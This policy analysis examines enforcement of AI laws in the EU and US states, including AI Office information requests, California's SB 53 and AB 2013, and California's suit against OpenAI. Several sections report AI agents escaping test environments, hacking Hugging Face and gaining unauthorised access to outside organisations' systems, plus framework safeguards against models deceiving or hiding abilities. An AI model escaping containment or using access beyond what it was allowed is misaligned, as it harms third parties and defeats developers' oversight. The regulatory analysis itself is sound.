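The summary template came so late that a company could hardly have finished a summary by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, four providers had published one, so that excuse was weak. For a large developer, the main drawback is probably what the summary reveals, since a list of scraped websites can help competitors and copyright holders who want to sue. In the capacity model, the expected fine in the first year was zero, so the only providers with reason to publish were those that had almost nothing to lose from disclosure or wanted to publish anyway. The four early publishers fit that description.

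The researchers' findings drew press coverage in March, and the Commission had been asking providers informally about copyright before it could compel them to answer. Both may have improved compliance, but their effects can't be separated from that of the Commission's approaching power to fine. Pressure without a penalty had limits, though, since some companies ignored the informal questions.

The same companies have another year to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. None of the summaries that the lab lists for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google covers such a model, but Microsoft has already published summaries for its 2023 models Phi-1 and Phi-2.

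The power to fine is therefore the most likely reason most large developers published something, but they did not publish much. A missing summary is an obvious violation, whereas the AI Office would have to argue that a vague one fails the Act's requirement to be "sufficiently detailed". A company that wants to reveal as little as possible therefore has good reason to publish a vague summary. Websites similarly responded to the GDPR by adding cookie notices without a proper way to refuse.

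### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them to Euractiv that week. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions.

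The accounts differ on when OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. In September, according to Cornelißen, the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies but did not say whether either had received a formal request. The requests had gone mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the AI Office informally. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

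OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the companies that received the security questions in August, with Virkkunen naming them only later. Her statement to the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world supports this (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Alternatively, the AI Office may have sent the two companies separate requests in the autumn. This seems more likely, because it fits better with the Commission's September remarks and with two press accounts, but the Commission has not published a list of recipients with dates. Euronews reported that the Office acted after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, and Bloomberg dated the requests to October.

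| 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's power to fine model providers begins |
| 24 August | First formal requests, on security and on copyright |
| 9 October | Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| November | Press reports of further questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January |

The November questions were more specific. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

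*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's 4 December report, which cited people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings in December or January would come four to five months after the August requests, or two to three months after requests sent in October. The equivalent step took two to four months in the platform cases that ended in fines.

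### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

Incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 prompted these questions. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), after a legal nonprofit had filed its own suit. The EU case is harder in one respect, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market.

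Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), sets out both sides of whether the Act applies to testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that it very clearly doesn't. In his view, lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from tests, and it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service.

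An unnamed Commission official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during tests, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said the Hugging Face attack was such a case, and Euronews noted that it had also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That comparison shows why people would want the Act to apply, but not whether it does. A law on laboratory safety covers the laboratory, whereas the AI Act regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an accidental escape doesn't clearly fit.

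The Commission also told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks lasts "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, the violation is the company's poor risk assessment, and the escape is evidence of it. Bloomberg's sources described the possible case in much the same way. This looks like the stronger argument, because the Commission wouldn't have to show that anyone put the escaped agent into service. But it still depends on the Act covering the model.

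Which model escaped therefore matters a great deal. The claim that a provider's duties cover the earlier tests is fairly strong if the provider already sells the model in the EU or later releases it there, and weaker if the model never leaves the company. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that OpenAI's own technical report gave the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Andrš argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

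Another difficulty is that both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, at a time when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that a fine for conduct in that period would be retroactive. A fine for conduct from August onwards would be easier to defend, which may be why the Commission asked in November how they had changed their practices.

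The duty to report incidents could provide a simpler case. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on a May incident in which its models left their test environment. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident involving its agents, but wouldn't say when it had received the report. OpenAI could still argue that the research exemption covers the May incident, but having reported one escape, it would find it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover such incidents at all.

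### What drew the AI Office's attention

The AI Office's response to the missing summaries covered more companies, but its response to the incidents was stronger. It wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright within three weeks of gaining its powers, so it had almost certainly identified the violators beforehand. Those requests took little effort, and a company could fix the problem by publishing a summary. Four months later, there are no reports of formal proceedings over a missing or inadequate summary.

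OpenAI and Anthropic have received much closer attention. When asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a European Commission spokesperson told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models. The Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October about models escaping control. Further questions to the two companies followed, and Bloomberg named only these two as likely targets of formal proceedings.

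Both companies had also published training-data summaries for several models, while the companies that ignored the duty entirely are mostly less prominent. If the AI Office had ranked companies by the number of missing summaries, it would have started with Google, which has 14 models on the lab's list. Google reported its own security incident in September, when a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test, so it may face questions about that too.

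The AI Office might have to choose because its staff is limited. Agence Europe reported in spring 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Even so, enforcing the summary requirement is a small task compared with policing the millions of websites subject to the GDPR. Only 13 companies account for all 46 missing summaries, and the AI Office could reasonably send each of them a deadline. If it then opened proceedings against one that missed the deadline, the others would have good reason to take the duty seriously. Judging the quality of the 80 existing summaries would take much more work, because someone would have to decide whether vague answers give enough detail.

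The AI Office may have planned to act on the summaries gradually, and the incidents may have overtaken that plan. Its first steps resemble the bottom of the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but that approach works only if companies believe that harsher steps will follow if they don't comply. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough by itself to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political support.

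An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, also points out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office can discover that a summary is missing with a web search, but unless it uses its power to test a model, it can't tell whether a company has assessed the model's risks properly until something goes wrong. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, therefore want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Without it, the AI Office will depend on incidents to find the most serious violations, and companies that have avoided an incident will have little reason to expect a case against them.

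## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In November, California sued OpenAI, which is based there, over the Hugging Face attack that also prompted the EU's questions to the company. The state has had the first American law on frontier developers since January 2026, but the suit relied on two much older laws that apply to any business.

### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. McKay, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples. These large developers must:

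- publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
- send that office a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about their compliance with the framework.

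A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's or user's control. It excludes some risks, such as those from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form (Mayer Brown, 2025). Beyond this definition, the company largely decides what its framework contains.

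Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours, and the largest developers in well under an hour. The fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, since that costs little. But delaying a major release by a week could cost far more than $1 million, so in the capacity model even a guaranteed fine would not make the delay worthwhile.

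New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | over $500 million | over $500 million |
| Incident reports | within 15 days | within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
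| Enforcer | attorney general | attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York has already opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Frontier developers will find it harder to go unnoticed than employers covered by New York City's hiring law, because few unregistered companies are large enough to have to register.

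Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and it applies from the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits would provide an outside check on developers' claims, which the EU mostly lacks. There could be a shortage of qualified auditors, as there was of notified bodies for medical devices, though only a handful of companies will need one.

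### How developers have complied with SB 53

Publishing a framework was the easy part of compliance because several large developers already had voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and xAI's is dated 31 December, the day before the law took effect.

Outsiders can't tell how well companies have met the other duties, because California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, as ZwillGen explains. So researchers can't count missing reports as they counted missing training-data summaries in the EU.

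The first prominent allegation of a violation therefore concerned published documents. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework sorts models by risk, and chief executive Sam Altman said this was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

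OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said this model had shown no such ability in its tests, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

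OpenAI's position is weak because it explained its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model, when it could have corrected the framework beforehand. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid a violation by rewording its framework, and vague wording makes a violation less likely. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law required little more than choosing a voluntary plan, being honest about it and following it.

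The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, there is no public sign of a case over the release. The office may not have dismissed the complaint, but other developers have learned nothing from it about how strictly the state will interpret their frameworks.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

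SB 53's authors worried most about disasters, so a critical safety incident must meet a high bar. The term covers:

1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

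Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack. The deception category comes closest to covering it, because OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, but OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers the gap a mistake. Wiener had written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

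The attack led to calls for a stricter law. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked in August for amendments to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). A company that expects lawsuits may well prefer a specific rule it can show it followed. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

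California has moved in the opposite direction from the one the EU took with its high-risk rules, probably because a visible accident exposed a gap in a law that companies could already meet.

### The training-data law

California's other AI transparency law, AB 2013, covers many more companies. Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use must post a summary of its training data. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models. It applies to systems released since January 2022, and the first summaries were due on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some of the 12 topics a summary must cover, such as who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information.

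California's AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer-protection statute. The state Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. But the attorney general had issued no guidance and brought no cases when the Institute for Law & AI reviewed AB 2013.

The companies that published a summary disclosed little. OpenAI's single statement covers all its systems and names only broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary is similarly broad. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance "broad and vague" at best, and notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't tell copyright holders whether their work is in the data. An artist who wants to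 know whether a model trained on one of their drawings might get a source and a range of dates to check.

xAI's California disclosure dates from the day before the deadline, but in early March researchers had still found no summary from the company under the EU's more demanding rule. Neither government could yet fine xAI directly, so it probably complied in California because writing a page of generalities takes almost no effort.

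xAI had also sued to block the law two days before xAI's disclosure. Its 55-page complaint argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, which would be an unconstitutional taking of property, and compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment (PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). It also calls the law too vague. In January it asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued.

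On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to temporarily suspend the law against xAI. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The appeal concerns only the temporary suspension, and the duty to publish remains in force.

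California's defence of AB 2013 may make it harder to penalise companies for vague summaries later, because the state is stressing how little the law demands. Its lawyers say that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Judge Danielle Forrest raised the opposite worry at the hearing, asking California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

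The ruling could affect more than training data rules. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. If the judges agreed, developers could try the same argument against California's and New York's requirements to publish safety frameworks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026, less than seven weeks after serving the company with a subpoena. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision that lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that interferes with rights a whole community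 shares.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control while deliberately leaving out the safeguards it builds into released models. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27.

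Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. In an August report on the attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, the two would owe $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting misleading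 communications about its pelvic mesh products individually. Counting OpenAI's statements the same way could lead to a penalty far above SB 53's maximum.

The complaint's caption does not list SB 53, although two of the main allegations, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored its own internal policies, resemble violations of it. One likely reason is that the attack probably fell outside the law's definition of an incident. OpenAI's internal policies may also differ from its published framework. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines, while the older laws let a judge order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

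The state could still use SB 53 indirectly. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the Unfair Competition Law makes a violation of any other law "independently actionable". If evidence emerges in the case that OpenAI broke its framework, Bonta could add that as another unlawful practice.

### Older laws reached developers first

Other states have taken the same route without a frontier law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT despite warnings that it was harmful to users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) described the suit as apparently the first of its kind by a state. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance,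 with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to users, especially children, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

States also responded to the Hugging Face attack within weeks. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. Four nonprofits went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, also under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies can reliably control its models. The nonprofits are seeking court orders because private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that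 law.

General laws have clearly affected AI developers sooner and more forcefully than the new AI laws. They don't depend on compute thresholds or lists of incidents, and judges already know how to apply them. Dozens of attorneys general and private groups can also each bring their own cases. Even a developer that expects no action from California over its framework has to consider that Florida might act against its product.

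These laws, however, usually come into play after something has gone wrong, and nearly all the state suits so far target OpenAI, the company with the most publicity. A claim of deception also needs a misleading statement, so a developer that promises less faces less legal risk. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to make public commitments, which officials in any state can compare with what the company did. The frameworks containing these commitments may matter more as evidence in such suits than as a basis for $1 million fines.

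It is less clear whether California has enough staff to use both routes. The attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and technologists for enforcement, according to Jenner & Block's *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*. The OpenAI case will probably occupy many of the people who might otherwise review frameworks or training-data summaries, especially if OpenAI keeps resisting subpoenas.

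### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could end much of this state regulation before New York or Illinois brings a first case. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have banned state AI regulation, but removed the ban. That November, Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposing a similar provision in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). The next month the group opposed an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, the communications regulator, into whether it could override state AI laws (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). President Trump also signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

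None of these attempts has stopped the frontier laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and a regulator such as the FCC can override one only if Congress has given it the power. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 well after all four attempts, so the threat evidently didn't deter them. Companies haven't succeeded so far either. Besides its California case, xAI sued Colorado over its AI law in April 2026 (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

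The threat of a federal override can still weaken compliance, because a developer that expects the federal government to cancel a state law has the same reason to wait as one that expects an extension. It has less reason to delay complying with generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. The ban on state AI laws that Congress rejected in 2025 exempted them, and a new ban probably would too, since few members of Congress would vote to stop their own states from suing over fraud. A federal override could therefore remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act while leaving most of California's case against OpenAI intact.

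## What decides between extension, selective enforcement and neglect

California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months without a public case, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet started. It is too early to tell whether California is starting slowly, as the European Commission did under the DSA, or will bring no cases at all, as seems to have happened with New York City's hiring law. In older cases, widespread noncompliance came before extensions, selective enforcement and neglect alike, so other factors must help decide which one follows.

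Neglect means that the duty stays in force but the regulator brings few or no cases, whatever its reasons. It is easier to observe than loss of credibility, which depends on what companies expect. Three explanations seem plausible:

- Lawmakers extend a deadline when companies lack something they need from others, such as a certificate or a standard.
- Regulators enforce selectively when companies could have complied and the regulator can open cases itself.
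- Regulators neglect a rule when violations are hard to see and they wait for complaints.

| Case | Regulated parties | Who was unready | Could companies comply in time? | How violations come to light | Enforcer | Response | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, website consent | Millions of sites | Site owners | Yes | Anyone can look; complaints | National authorities | Selective enforcement | Sites with a reject option rose from 3% to 31% in six years |
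| Medical devices | Makers with 21,400 old certificates | Certifiers and makers | Many could not | Missing certificate | National authorities | Four extensions, including diagnostics | Certificates still behind; lighter rules proposed |
| Card payments | Banks and payment companies | Banks, payment companies, shops | Not on their own | Companies' own reports | National authorities | Forbearance with an end date | Noncompliant payments fell from 60% to 11% |
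| US car emissions | A handful of carmakers | Carmakers, unequally | GM mostly, Chrysler no | Tests before sale | EPA | Extensions with interim limits | Converters on most 1975 cars; full limits years late |
| DSA, largest platforms | 19 services at first | Platforms | Yes | Requests, test purchases | European Commission | Selective enforcement | Three fines |
| New York hiring law | Unknown number of employers | Employers and regulator | Mostly | Complaints | One city department | Neglect | No known fine |
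| AI Act, bans and staff literacy | Companies and public bodies | National authorities | Yes | Complaints, where anyone takes them | National authorities, many missing | Neglect | No reported fines; literacy duty softened |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Unknown number of companies | Standards bodies, governments, Commission | Partly | Inspections, complaints | National authorities, many missing | Extension | New dates not reached |
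| AI Act, training-data summaries | At least 32 providers | Providers | Not on the first day, but within months | Web search | AI Office | A year without fines, then requests | Known summaries rose from 5 to 80 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers | Unclear | Yes | Published frameworks; confidential reports | Attorney general | No public case | State sued OpenAI under older laws |

The response column is simplified, because one law can go through several stages. New York City twice delayed enforcing its hiring law and then neglected it, and France temporarily held off penalizing websites over cookies before it fined Google and Meta. SB 53 is in the table for comparison, since nobody has shown that most developers broke it.

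### When companies are waiting for someone else

Device makers needed certifiers, many companies with high-risk AI were waiting for standards, and a bank could not check a card payment unless the shop's systems supported the check. All of them got more time, as the first explanation predicts. The carmakers fit less well. GM was nearly ready when the EPA granted the first suspension, and the EPA acted largely for fear of stopping assembly lines. Colorado also fits badly, because its legislature postponed the state's AI law after failing to agree on a rewrite.

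The carmakers' case suggests that regulators also grant extensions because strict enforcement would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. It would have hurt car workers, patients and online shoppers. This reason is weaker for high-risk AI, because job applicants would lose much less if an employer had to stop using its CV-sorting software for a while.

Recent EU laws offer a wider test. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of its simplification work lists five postponements between April 2025 and June 2026, covering sustainability reporting, large companies' duty to check for harm in their supply chains, a similar duty for batteries, chemical labels and high-risk AI. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Green Deal Simplification Tracker* adds the law against products linked to deforestation, which lawmakers postponed for a second time in December 2025.

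The battery rule fits the first explanation, since the Commission had not published guidelines due in February 2025. The two sustainability laws fit it less well. The Council said it postponed them to reduce complexity and make companies more competitive, and EU leaders had asked for the postponement a few weeks earlier. A missing tool doesn't guarantee an extension. The EU's packaging rules began to apply on 12 August 2026, although nine days earlier the Commission still had no common method for checking the limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in food packaging.

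Both motives were present in the AI Act's case from the start. In July 2025, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025) described a possible delay as part of a wider push to simplify digital rules, with the dates moving if compliance tools were late. The political mood made lawmakers willing to postpone AI duties, and the late standards probably determined which ones they postponed.

The postponed laws also show that an extension tends to be followed by another extension or a lighter duty. In November 2026 ministers approved moving the date for chemical labels again, from 2028 to 2030, more than a year before the 2028 date arrived. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) attributes the change to aligning the timetable with two related laws, so companies were not waiting for anything. Ten months after postponing sustainability reporting,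 lawmakers limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. A company with 900 employees that had not prepared for the duty therefore never had to spend the money. The same amendments moved the deadline for governments to write the supply-chain duty into national law for the second time, from 2027 to July 2028.

Lawmakers have delayed three of the six postponed laws more than once and narrowed others. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) expects the AI Act's extension to solve little because she thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and the amendments mostly bought time. If she is right, pressure for relief will continue even after the missing standards arrive.

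### How often official bodies miss their own dates

The standards bodies, governments and Commission officials who missed dates under the AI Act were not unusual. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, counted 2,684 legal deadlines for American federal agencies to propose or finish rules between 1995 and 2014. The agencies met 47.4% of them. Mastrodimos (2023) calls agency delay "a chronic problem", and Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, note that agencies sometimes never issue the required rule. Missed official deadlines are therefore weak evidence that a particular law will fail.

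Agencies met more than 70% of their 188 deadlines in 2000 but fewer than 35% of their 180 in 2011, so the number of deadlines doesn't explain the failures by itself. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two large new laws, on health insurance and financial regulation, which required complex rules within a few years. Atherley notes that agencies typically need 500 to 600 days just to finish a rule they have already proposed. The AI Act's standards had a similar problem. The Commission allowed about two years for them, but the first took 41 months.

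*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines make agencies act only modestly faster. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect without the usual prior public comment. Holding the standards bodies more firmly to their April 2025 deadline might have produced standards sooner, but perhaps worse ones.

Agencies did much better when a court set the date, meeting nearly 80% of just under 600 such deadlines. Most of these applied to two agencies with long experience of being sued, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the gap also appears within the Environmental Protection Agency, which met 64.5% of the deadlines in its statutes and almost 90% of those set by courts. Court deadlines may be easier to meet because judges or the parties often choose them after work has begun.

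Atherley's example is a rule on hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. A union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the workplace safety agency for limits in 1993, but little happened over the next nine years. A suit over the delay failed in 1997, and a second succeeded in 2002. The agency then agreed to a timetable and met both deadlines, issuing the final rule in 2006.

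Outsiders can't count on such a judgment. According to Sylvester (2024), some federal courts automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several. Someone must also be able to sue. Wu (2025) quotes a 1980 ruling that delay can deprive companies, their competitors and the public of "rights and economic opportunities", but Atherley found that often only Congress suffers a harm that courts recognise, and in practice it cannot sue. The EU has a similar weakness. The Commission can bring cases against governments that have named no AI authority, but it has itself missed deadlines under the AI Act.

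### Finding violations and opening cases

The DSA fits the second explanation best. The companies could comply, the Commission knew who they were, and it opened cases against most of them. The training-data summaries also fit it so far, although the AI Office has only sent requests for them.

The GDPR is a mixed example. National authorities could open cases themselves, and they fined the largest companies. But they brought few cases over cookies, so most website owners experienced something close to neglect. The power to open a case matters less when there are millions of violators.

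New York City's hiring law should have led to selective enforcement if the Comptroller's auditors are right that DCWP could investigate without a complaint, but the agency hardly tried to. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints under the law as of mid-2024, and DCWP had no other reliable way to learn which employers used covered software. An enforcer evidently needs both the power to open cases and a way to find them. According to DLA Piper, DCWP has since promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That would address the problem more directly than waiting for better complaints.

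Some violations of the AI Act's bans and literacy duty would be easy enough to notice, such as a school using emotion recognition on its pupils, but many countries had no authority to receive a complaint. The third explanation leaves out this cause of neglect. A better complaints form would help only where a regulator exists but can't see violations.

Relying on complaints does not by itself lead to neglect. Complaints from noyb and other groups started several of the largest GDPR cases. These groups could look at a website, record the violation and write to an authority within a day, but a rejected job applicant can't do that with a hiring tool.

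### How much the number of violators predicts

Pairs of similar cases help to show whether widespread noncompliance predicts much once these features are known.

Shortly before the deadlines for card payments and medical devices, most card payments still broke the rule, and certifiers had issued fewer than a tenth as many new device certificates as were due to expire. Those figures suggested more delay for both, but card payments were not delayed again. The main difference was that device makers had to wait for certifiers. But the harm to patients and the much longer certification process also made devices harder, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate a single cause.

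Early figures for the GDPR and the New York law were also similar. Nearly all the websites that researchers tracked in 2018 had no way to refuse cookies, and investigators found no audit report from 95% of the New York employers they checked. Yet France fined Google within eight months, while New York has no known fine after more than three years. The visibility of violations explains part of the difference, but the possible fines were also far larger in Europe. The GDPR also had about thirty national enforcers, so France could act while Ireland was slow, whereas only one department enforced the New York law.

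The closest comparison is within the AI Act itself, where the same lawmakers considered two sets of rules in the same political climate. In June 2026 they approved postponing the high-risk duties but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The model providers had also received help late, and most large ones had missed the duty to publish training-data summaries. But by 2026 the template and the code of practice existed, there were few providers, and the Commission was ready to supervise them itself. The Act had also given providers a year without fines, which probably reduced the pressure for an extension.

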